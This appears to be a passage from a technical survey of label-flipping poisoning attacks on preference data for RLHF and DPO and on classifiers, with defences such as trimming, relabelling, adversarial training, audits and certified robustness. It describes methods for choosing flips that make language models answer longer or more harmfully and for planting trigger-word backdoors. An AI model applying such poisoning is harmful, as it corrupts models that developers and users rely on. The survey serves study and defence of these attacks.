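Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. At the start of training, z is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with β = 0.1, z rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. If an attacker had flipped the label, the same change would raise the loss to 0.765, so training would instead raise the loser's probability relative to the winner's.

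### Early comparisons with random flips

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model give longer answers, which cost more to produce and, where providers charge by length, more to buy. Their method, RankPoison, chooses flips in three steps:

1. The attacker keeps only comparisons in which the shorter answer won.
2. Using a reward model trained on clean labels, the attacker keeps those with the smallest gap between the two scores, up to a quarter of the dataset. Flipping these should do little harm to the model's other behaviour.
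3. The attacker flips the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

They tested it on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, which they trained with RLHF to avoid harmful answers.

| Labels | Average answer length, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | | 7.41% |
| 5% flipped at random | 73.5 | 57.09% | 13.65% |
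| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.10% | 9.90% |

Wang and colleagues drew the "random" flips from the comparisons that passed step 1, so every flip rewarded a longer answer, whereas blind flips would often reward a shorter one. The table therefore shows what steps 2 and 3 add for an attacker who already flips in a useful direction, and probably understates the advantage over blind flipping. Only step 2 requires a model.

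RankPoison also created a backdoor triggered by a word that already occurred in the data. When the attacker flipped preference labels only on prompts containing "How", the model gave longer answers to 70.15% of questions beginning with that word and to 54.37% of other prompts.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the opposite rule against DPO. The attacker trains a model on the clean labels and flips the comparisons with the highest z, which are those where the model most strongly favours the winner. This resembles flipping the examples farthest from an SVM's boundary. The two rules suit different aims, since Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the model harmless, while Pathmanathan and colleagues wanted to make it harmful.

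Their best-known result is for a backdoor attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to the end of some prompts and flips the labels of those comparisons. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2 7B after five epochs, changing 0.5% of the data (about 212 comparisons) gave a rating of 3.42 when the comparisons were chosen and 2.26 when they were picked at random. Random selection needed 4% of the data, eight times as much, to reach 3.43. Selection helped less when the attacker flipped labels without editing prompts. In those tests, on Mistral 7B, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and both are very large shares of the data.

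According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, simple anomaly detection did not stop the attacks on DPO.

An attacker could also compute z on a surrogate model. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked whether three models ranked the same comparisons highest. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% of their top 0.5% in common, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, while Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. They concluded that the influential comparisons depend on the model. But overlap is an imperfect measure of whether an attack transfers, because two quite different sets of flips can do the same damage.

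### Each flip as a fixed vector

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, from May 2026, treats the choice of flips as a problem in adding vectors. "Offline" means the developers collect all the comparisons before training. The theory covers log-linear policies, which give each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a fixed list of features and θ is the list of weights that training adjusts.

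Let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. For a log-linear policy that starts from reference weights θ_ref, the DPO formula simplifies to

z = β d·(θ − θ_ref).

The gradient of the loss is −βσ(−z)d under the true label and +βσ(z)d under the false one. Because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to 1, a flip shifts the gradient by exactly βd, whatever the weights are. If the model favours neither answer (z = 0), removing the true label and adding the false one each contribute half of the shift. If it strongly favours the winner (z = 3), removing the true label contributes 5% and adding the false one 95%. The same identity holds for logistic regression, with a single input in place of the difference between two answers.

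An attacker can use it to aim for a particular model. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at weights θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss there, summed over all comparisons. The attacker needs a set of flips with

Σ βdᵢ = −g†.

The gradient at θ† is then zero. The training loss has a single minimum because it includes a penalty on large changes to the weights, so training ends at θ†. If the sum misses by ε, the trained weights end up within ε/m of θ†, where m is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves.

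For instance, suppose g† is (−3, −1) and three of the comparisons have βd equal to (2, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Flipping the first two gives (3, 1), which equals −g†, so the attack reaches the target exactly. Flipping the first and third gives (3, 0), which does not. With many comparisons and features, deciding whether any set of flips reaches a given target is NP-hard.

### Two ways to find the flips

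The paper's first algorithm, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), looks for the smallest set. If each comparison could count any whole number of times, the possible sums would form a regular grid, or lattice, and standard algorithms could find a grid point near the target. But their answer might use one comparison five times and another minus twice. BAL-A therefore minimizes

(distance from the target)² + M² × (sum of the squared counts),

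which discourages both repeated use and unnecessary flips. If M is too large, however, flipping nothing scores best. The paper proves that no single M works for every dataset.

The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) is greedy and much faster. It starts with the target, −g†, picks the comparison whose vector lines up best with it, subtracts that vector, and repeats with the remainder until the budget runs out. The paper proves that this finds the right flips if no two vectors point in similar or opposite directions. But the rule as printed ignores the sign of the alignment, so when that condition fails it can choose a flip whose vector points away from the remaining target.

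The experiments used comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which comes from Reddit. They fitted 768 weights to features from a frozen text encoder and did not train a full language model. To guarantee that a solution existed, the researchers chose some flips without revealing them to the algorithms, calculated the resulting target, and tested whether the algorithms could recover the flips. In one test with 50 comparisons and seven planted flips, BAL-A found all seven in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A found them in 0.00014 seconds. With 401 comparisons and ten planted flips, BMP-A recovered more of the flips when the comparisons' vectors pointed in dissimilar directions.

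These tests show that the algorithms can solve the vector problem, but they reveal less about the harm to the model. After BAL-A's attack, the trained model was very close to the one produced by the planted flips. But it was about as close at settings of M where BAL-A missed most of those flips, which the paper attributes to the small training set. Closeness is therefore weak evidence that the attack succeeded. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with random flips.

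In October, the same three researchers compared three ways of flipping 30% of 160,000 SHP comparisons in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, to measure how far each attacked model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean labels. Random flips gave 0.041, averaged over ten runs. Flipping the comparisons with the longest vectors gave 0.155, and BMP-A gave 0.289, seven times as much as random flips. The target for BMP-A was a model as far from the starting point as the clean one but in the opposite direction.

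Yang and colleagues call a 30% budget a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. In smaller tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, BMP-A with a 5% budget canceled only about a third of the gradient at the target.

### What the attacker must know

Those three attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. Random flipping requires no such knowledge. Ranking comparisons by the length of d requires the features, but not the labels or any training settings. BMP-A requires the features, all the comparisons with their labels, β, the reference model and any penalty on the weights, because the clean gradient at the target depends on all of these. The attacker does not have to retrain the victim's model to test a candidate flip, but the theory assumes exact access to the model's features.

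For a general neural network, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount,

β [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

but this vector changes as the weights change. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes what goes wrong. An attacker can calculate every comparison's vector at the target weights, at the cost of separate gradient calculations for each one, and choose flips that make the total gradient zero there. But that only makes the target a place where training could stop. The loss of a deep network can have many such places, and nothing ensures that training will reach the attacker's. A small remaining gradient doesn't guarantee a similar model either.

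In RLHF, if the reward is a linear function of fixed features, each flip again shifts the reward model's gradient by a fixed vector. But the language model then trains on the reward model's scores, and the theorem does not cover that stage.

### How many flips an attack needs

If every feature vector has norm at most 1, every βd has norm at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models with a lower β were easier to poison. This is consistent with the bound, even though β is in the denominator, because g† also depends on β. In a log-linear model with no extra penalty, the loss depends only on β(θ − θ_ref), so halving β doubles how far any set of labels, clean or flipped, moves the weights.

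Since g† is a sum over all comparisons, the minimum number of flips for a fixed target also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. An attacker must therefore control a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Nika and colleagues proved in 2025 that when an attacker adds new comparisons instead of flipping labels, the number of additions must likewise grow linearly with the size of the original dataset.

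Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, look for a smaller set of flips that has the same effect as an existing set. For a reward model with fixed features, the effect depends only on the sum of the flipped comparisons' vectors. With one feature, for example, flipping a single comparison with d = 3 has the same effect as flipping three with d = 1. Their method, Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM), uses a linear program to find the smallest total number of flips, allowing fractional ones, and then rounds the result. It helps when there are many more comparisons than features, because more sets of flips then share the same sum. By the same reasoning, a model with more features generally takes more flips to attack.

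They applied PCM to RankPoison's flips, again 5% of the labels, and trained three language models with DPO. Training changed all of each model's weights, so the theory, which assumes fixed features, was only an approximation. The table shows how much longer the answers became than with clean labels, so 0.44 means 44% longer.

| Dataset and model | Reduction in flips | Length increase, RankPoison | Length increase, with PCM |
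|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 1.63 | 1.27 |

PCM reduced the number of flips more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has less than half as many, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, PCM didn't reduce the number of flips at all. But the larger reduction on HH-RLHF came with a weaker attack, and for Phi-3.5-mini the attack's effect halved. RankPoison with 30% fewer flips might have done as well as PCM, but the main results don't include that test.

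### Dropping the comparisons that could do the most harm

In their October paper, Yang and colleagues base a defence on the fixed-vector identity. They score each comparison by β‖d‖, the most that flipping it can shift the gradient. Swapping the winner and loser reverses d without changing its length, so the defender can still calculate this score from the poisoned dataset. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores before training, whether or not anyone flipped them. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the highest-scoring ones the least weight.

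With N comparisons, Trim-K guarantees that no attack with K or fewer flips can move the average gradient away from that of clean DPO by more than

(error from dropping data) + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. From this, the paper derives limits on how far the weights and the model's answer probabilities can drift, however long training lasts. The limits hold if the policy is log-linear, the weights stay within a bounded region and K is at least the true number of flips.

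The guarantee doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores. The paper bounds the first term by (Kδ + S)/N, but without a defence, K flips can move the average gradient by at most S/N. The bound a defender can calculate from the scores is therefore looser with trimming than without it. The actual error from dropping data may be much smaller, but measuring it requires clean labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not rank defences.

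The table gives the KL divergence from the clean model in experiments that flipped 30% of the 160,000 comparisons and set K to the true number of flips, 48,000. The "penalty" is an extra term that keeps the weights near their starting values.

| Training method | Random flips | Highest-score flips | BMP-A flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
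| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best against the attacker who flips exactly the comparisons that it removes. Against BMP-A, it did worse than no defence. Trim-K removed only 42% of BMP-A's flips, so the share of false labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to about 25%, and the model also lost many correct labels. Most of the improvement against BMP-A came from the penalty, and WDPO, an older method, did better still. The correction for random flips was the best defence against them but made the chosen flips far more damaging, even though the defender knew the exact flip rate.

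These defences also change the model when nobody attacks. On clean data, with the defender still assuming 48,000 flips, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K moved it by 0.007. The penalty alone moved it by 0.069, more than random flips of 30% of the labels did without a defence. These figures measure distance from the clean model, not the quality of answers, so a larger shift doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

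Trim-K with the penalty can do more harm than good when few labels are flipped. In the tests with 6,000 comparisons, Yang and colleagues measured the divergence on pairs of answers. When BMP-A flipped 5% of the SHP labels, the divergence was 0.015 for ordinary DPO and 0.030 for Trim-K with the penalty. At 30%, it was 0.110 for DPO and 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. K is also hard to set. With 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose K by comparing each result with a clean model, which a real defender would not have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best choice in eight of nine runs was K = 0, meaning no trimming.

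They also tried a small neural network with eight hidden units, which the guarantee does not cover. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 without a defence, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty. In this network a flip's effect changes during training, so they also tried recalculating the scores every 500 steps, which reduced the divergence with Trim-K and the penalty to 0.106.

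## Finding flipped labels and bounding their damage

A flipped label looks like any other label, so a defence has to assume something about how flipped labels differ from correct ones. Some methods assume that the attacker flipped labels at random, and others assume that the flipped points lie far from the decision boundary. An attacker whose flips don't fit a method's assumption may get past it.

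### Correcting for random flips

In an SVM's training problem, two examples affect each other through the product yᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). Biggio and colleagues proposed a simple correction to the matrix of these products. They assumed that each label is wrong with the same probability r, independently of the others, and replaced every product with its average under such flips. For two different examples, this multiplies the product by (1 − 2r)², or 0.36 when r is 20%. An example's product with itself stays the same, because yᵢ² is 1 whichever label is right.

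The correction stops individual examples from gaining very large weights. Suppose two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels, their similarity is 0.99, and no other examples affect them. An SVM can fit both labels only by giving each example a weight of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With the correction, the weight is 1/(1 − 0.36 × 0.99), or about 1.6. But C caps the weights, so if C is 1, both weights are 1 with or without the correction. The correction therefore matters mainly when C is large.

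Chosen flips violate the independence assumption. If an attacker flips a whole group of neighbouring examples, the false labels agree with one another, and the SVM can fit them without giving any of them a large weight. This may be why ALFA's flips still did so much damage to the corrected SVM.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues expected an aggressive attacker to flip labels far from the boundary, where most of a flipped example's neighbours would have the other label. Their defence finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example and, if at least a fraction η of them have the same label, gives the example that label.

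They tested relabelling against their own greedy attack, with 20 of 100 labels flipped and η at 0.5. It brought the error back to about its clean level on breast cancer diagnoses and spam, and close to it on handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error slightly. However, they chose k using 100 trusted examples, as many as the training set contained, so a defender who had those could have trained on them and ignored the suspect data.

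The method works much less well when flips cluster. Suppose each example takes the majority label of its 11 nearest neighbours, whose true labels all match its own. If the attacker flips 20% of the labels, evenly spread, the majority is wrong for only about 1% of examples. If the attacker instead puts all of those flips in a region that holds a third of the data, 60% of the labels there are false, and the majority is wrong for about 75% of the region's examples. Relabelling then raises the share of false labels in the whole dataset from 20% to 25%. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips to future work.

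### Training against a simulated attacker

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a defence called FLORAL, which treats training as a game between an SVM and a simulated attacker. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker ranks the training examples by their weights αᵢ in the current SVM.
2. The attacker takes the B examples with the largest weights and flips k of them at random. In the experiments, B was twice k.
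3. The SVM takes one gradient step on the altered labels and adjusts its weights to satisfy the usual constraints.

The next round starts again from the labels in the dataset. Because the attacker keeps reversing the labels of heavily weighted examples, the SVM can't depend on any one of them. If the dataset is already poisoned, some of these reversals restore correct labels, because examples with false labels often have large weights. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL neutralized 25 to 35% of the false labels.

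The comparison of defences used artificial data in which two classes form interlocking crescents. The attack flipped the labels of points far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table shows final accuracy on correctly labelled test points, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | Kernel correction | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
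| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 72.1% | 76.8% |

The kernel correction and relabelling helped little or not at all, even though Bal and colleagues set both methods' parameters to match the flip rate. Flipping distant points may have defeated the relabelling, because many of those points would be one another's neighbours. FLORAL did clearly better at flip rates of 15% and above.

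FLORAL's advantage was much smaller on film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, the language model RoBERTa scored 77.2%, and FLORAL scored 86.4% using features taken from RoBERTa. But a plain SVM on the same features scored 85.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from using an SVM. Neighbour relabelling lowered the SVM's score to 70.6%.

Bal and colleagues justify the simulated attacker's strategy by arguing that flipping support vectors does the most damage and that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot. In the 2012 SVM experiments, however, flipping the examples nearest the boundary did less harm than flipping at random. FLORAL's success may therefore come more from limiting and correcting heavily weighted examples than from anticipating a strong attack. FLORAL also did better than the other methods against two of the 2015 searches and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues.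 Bal and colleagues prove that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium of the game, but the proof gives no limit on the damage from an attack. They also warn that FLORAL may work less well against other attacks.

### Auditing labels poisoned by FLIP

After testing three defences against their own attack, Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE, which looks for unusual examples in the internal features of a network trained on the poisoned labels. In October 2026, Dey and Islam showed that these features are poorly suited to finding false labels, because training on those labels changes the features until mislabelled images resemble their new class.

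One of their scores is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label from it. They measured how often a flipped label scored higher than a correct one, where 50% is chance. In an attack that relabelled mostly dogs as cats, the rate was 54.6% with the poisoned network's features. It rose to 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and to 99.5% with features from the original architecture trained on correct labels. A defender who had those correct labels would not need an audit, but the last figure shows that the poisoned network's features work poorly because it fitted false labels, not because it was trained with labels.

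A second score compares each image with the average features of every class and flags images that match another class better than the one they are labelled as. A defender who used this score with DINOv2 to catch 90% of the flips in the truck-to-deer attack would also delete 69 correctly labelled images. The defender would delete 8,555 with SPECTRE and 14,382 with a filter based on the poisoned network's loss.

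Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network, with these results over three runs:

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
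| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a network trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so part of the remaining 24.3% is ordinary misclassification.

Two detection methods with similar ranking scores gave very different results after retraining. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, ranked flipped dogs above correct labels 95.9% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the class averages. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the trigger still worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class averages. The ranking score counts every pair of labels in the dataset, whereas a defender deletes only the images at the top of the list, where Confident Learning found far fewer flips.

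The class averages were also the easiest score to evade. Dey and Islam gave an attacker the defender's code and let the attacker make only flips that scored below a threshold. When the attacker tried to evade the class averages, they caught 1.4% of the flips, while the neighbour score caught 58.5% of the same flips. An attacker trying to evade the neighbour score could make only five flips, compared with 579 for the class averages. But evasion weakened the backdoor, which by their figures worked less than 30% of the time even when the defender deleted nothing. This attacker chose among flips that FLIP had already proposed, and one who recomputed the flips to evade the audit might do better.

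The audit also depends on how well DINOv2's features suit the images. A nearest-neighbour rule using only these features reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they may work much less well on medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam did not test.

### When pruning keeps the wrong labels

Deleting data can also make an attack worse. Data pruning speeds up training by keeping only the most informative examples, and common rules keep those with the highest loss or the largest gradient. Examples with flipped labels tend to have high loss and large gradients, so these rules tend to keep them.

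Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, tested this against an attacker who knows the training data but not the networks the defender will use. The attacker trains a surrogate on the correct labels, picks the examples with the largest gradients and gives each a random wrong label.

Their own pruning rule, total rank variance, keeps examples of medium difficulty. The defender briefly trains three small networks on the poisoned data and ranks the examples by their loss on each network, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. An example with average rank ρ scores ρ(1 − ρ). An example in the middle scores 0.25, while a falsely labeled example with high loss on all three networks, at ρ = 0.95, scores about 0.05. The table shows accuracy after training on a quarter of CIFAR-10. The last column gives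 the share of false labels in that quarter when the attacker chose 25% of all the labels.

| Examples kept | No flips | 10% random | 10% chosen | 25% chosen | False labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 87.8% | 81.8% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 25% |
| Largest prediction errors | 83.6% | 27.5% | 46.3% | 9.4% | 87% |
| Easiest | 80.6% | 82.9% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Middling difficulty | 86.4% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 3.6% |

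Keeping the examples with the largest errors was disastrous even when the flips were random. Keeping the easiest examples removed almost every false label, but a network learns less from easy examples. Horváth and colleagues prove that if a rule ranks false labels above correct ones in at least 81.25% of pairs, the quarter of the data it keeps is no cleaner than a random quarter. The loss-based rules they measured ranked the false label higher in more than 92% of pairs.

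When a network trained on all the data without any defence, using a surrogate model to choose which labels to flip did only slightly more damage than flipping labels at random. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 87.8% for random flips and 86.6% for chosen ones. With 25% flipped, it was 77.7% and 74.9%. The attacker drew the replacement labels at random, and might have done more damage by choosing those too.

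The pruning rule works only if false labels are consistently harder for briefly trained networks to fit than correct ones. The BadLabel attack of Zhang, Song and colleagues breaks this condition, because networks fit its false labels first. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% human labelling errors, the rule scored 66.8%, while keeping the easiest examples scored 76.9%. Horváth and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defender's small networks.

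### Certificates from random flips

Unlike these defences, a certificate limits what a better attacker could do. It proves that a particular prediction would stay the same if any r or fewer training labels were different. So if the attacker flipped at most r labels, the prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack, though it may still be wrong.

A certificate covers every choice of flips, so it holds whatever the attacker knows about the data, the algorithm or the defence. It also works against backdoors, because an image with a trigger is another input to certify. By contrast, the guarantee for Trim-K, the defence for preference labels, limits how far the whole model can drift but does not guarantee any single answer.

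*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* starts from the idea that if a prediction survives many random flips, a few chosen ones cannot change it. The method works in three steps:

1. The defender considers every way of flipping each training label independently with probability q, and the classifier that would result from each. The final prediction is the one that these classifiers make most often, and p is the probability of getting it.
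2. The defender asks what happens if an attacker changes r labels before the random flips. The two collections of randomly flipped labels still overlap, and they overlap more as q approaches one half. Their KL divergence is r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q).
3. The defender compares this divergence with the majority's lead. With two classes, the prediction cannot change as long as

r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

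The formula gives these certified numbers of flips:

| Majority's share (p) | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 30% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 99.99% | 2 | 4 | 11 | 48 |

With more noise, the same majority certifies a prediction against more flips, but a large majority is harder to reach. By the squared law for random flips, a set of labels with 40% noise is only as useful as a clean set one twenty-fifth its size.

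Estimating p by retraining would be slow and would not give large certificates. Even if 100,000 retrained classifiers all agreed, a defender could be confident only that p was at least about 99.99%, which is enough for about 50 flips at q = 40%. The paper avoids retraining by using least squares, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels and the weights depend only on the inputs. Random flips turn this into a sum of independent random terms. Chernoff's inequality limits the probability that the sum falls on the other side of the boundary, so the certificate is proved rather than estimated statistically.

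On photographs of dogs and fish, the method certified correct predictions for 81.3% of test images against a number of label flips that would let an attacker reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. The certified classifier is less accurate than an undefended one when nobody attacks, scoring 94.5% compared with 99.1% on handwritten 1s and 7s. The certificates give a conservative estimate of overall accuracy under attack, because they allow for a different set of flips for every test image, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

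### Splitting the data and voting

Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, certifies predictions by counting votes. The defender divides the training set into separate parts by a rule that ignores the labels, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. That can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, shrinking the lead by at most two. If the winner leads by 2k + 1 votes, no k flips can change the prediction.

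Suppose 101 models vote on a photograph, 70 for "truck" and 31 for "deer". The lead is 39, or 2 × 19 + 1, so the prediction survives 19 flips. After 19 changed votes, "truck" still wins by 51 to 50. A twentieth flip could reverse the result, but only if each of the 20 flips changed a different model's vote from "truck" to "deer". The bound assumes that such flips exist, so the true number needed may be much higher.

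Splitting the training data into more parts reduces the share of votes each flip affects, but it also gives each model fewer labels to learn from. A label flipper can't change the images, so all the models can safely share features learned without labels from all the images.

### Exact certificates

An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips a prediction is sure to survive, so an attacker who chose well could change the prediction with one more. In plain least squares, the effects of flips on a prediction add up, so a defender can sort the labels by how far flipping each would push the prediction towards the other class, then count how many flips, largest first, are needed to change it. The limit is one fewer than that count. For example, if five correctly labelled points lie at |x| = 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, each pulls on the model by |x|. The pulls add up to 7, and the model reverses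 when the flipped points account for more than half of that. Flipping the far point contributes only 3, but flipping it together with one near point contributes 4, so every prediction survives any one flip but not the worst two.

Flips do not add up this way in SVMs or neural networks. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2025), Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues use the fact that a very wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. They write the conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy as constraints, which turns the attacker's bilevel problem into a single-level one. A solver can then search over all permitted flips at once and either find a set that changes the prediction or prove that none exists. Such searches can become very slow as the number of labels grows, and a network of ordinary width only approximates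 the SVM. Dey and Islam also note that exact certificates exist only for some architectures.

### Certified budgets and known attacks

FLIP's wave trigger worked almost every time with 1,000 flips among 50,000 labels. To certify a prediction against that many flips by voting, a defender would need a lead of 2,001 votes. That requires at least 2,001 models, and with exactly that many, each would train on about 25 labelled images and all would have to agree. If the defender instead used randomized smoothing, flipping each training label with probability q = 40%, the chance that a model trained on those labels disagreed with the certified prediction would have to be below about one in 10⁷¹.

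Smaller budgets are more realistic. If 1,000 models, each trained on 50 labels, gave "truck" 800 votes and no other class more than 100, the prediction would survive 349 flips. That would rule out FLIP's attack with 300 flips, which worked about half the time, but not its much stronger attack with 500.

Voting is harder to use when the training set is small or the attacked class is rare. Xiao and colleagues seriously damaged an SVM by flipping 20 of 200 labels. A vote needs at least 41 models to withstand 20 flips, which leaves each model about five labelled examples. Withstanding the 48 relabelled trucks in *Poisoned Acoustics* would take at least 97 models. The training set has about 182 trucks, so each model would get fewer than two on average.
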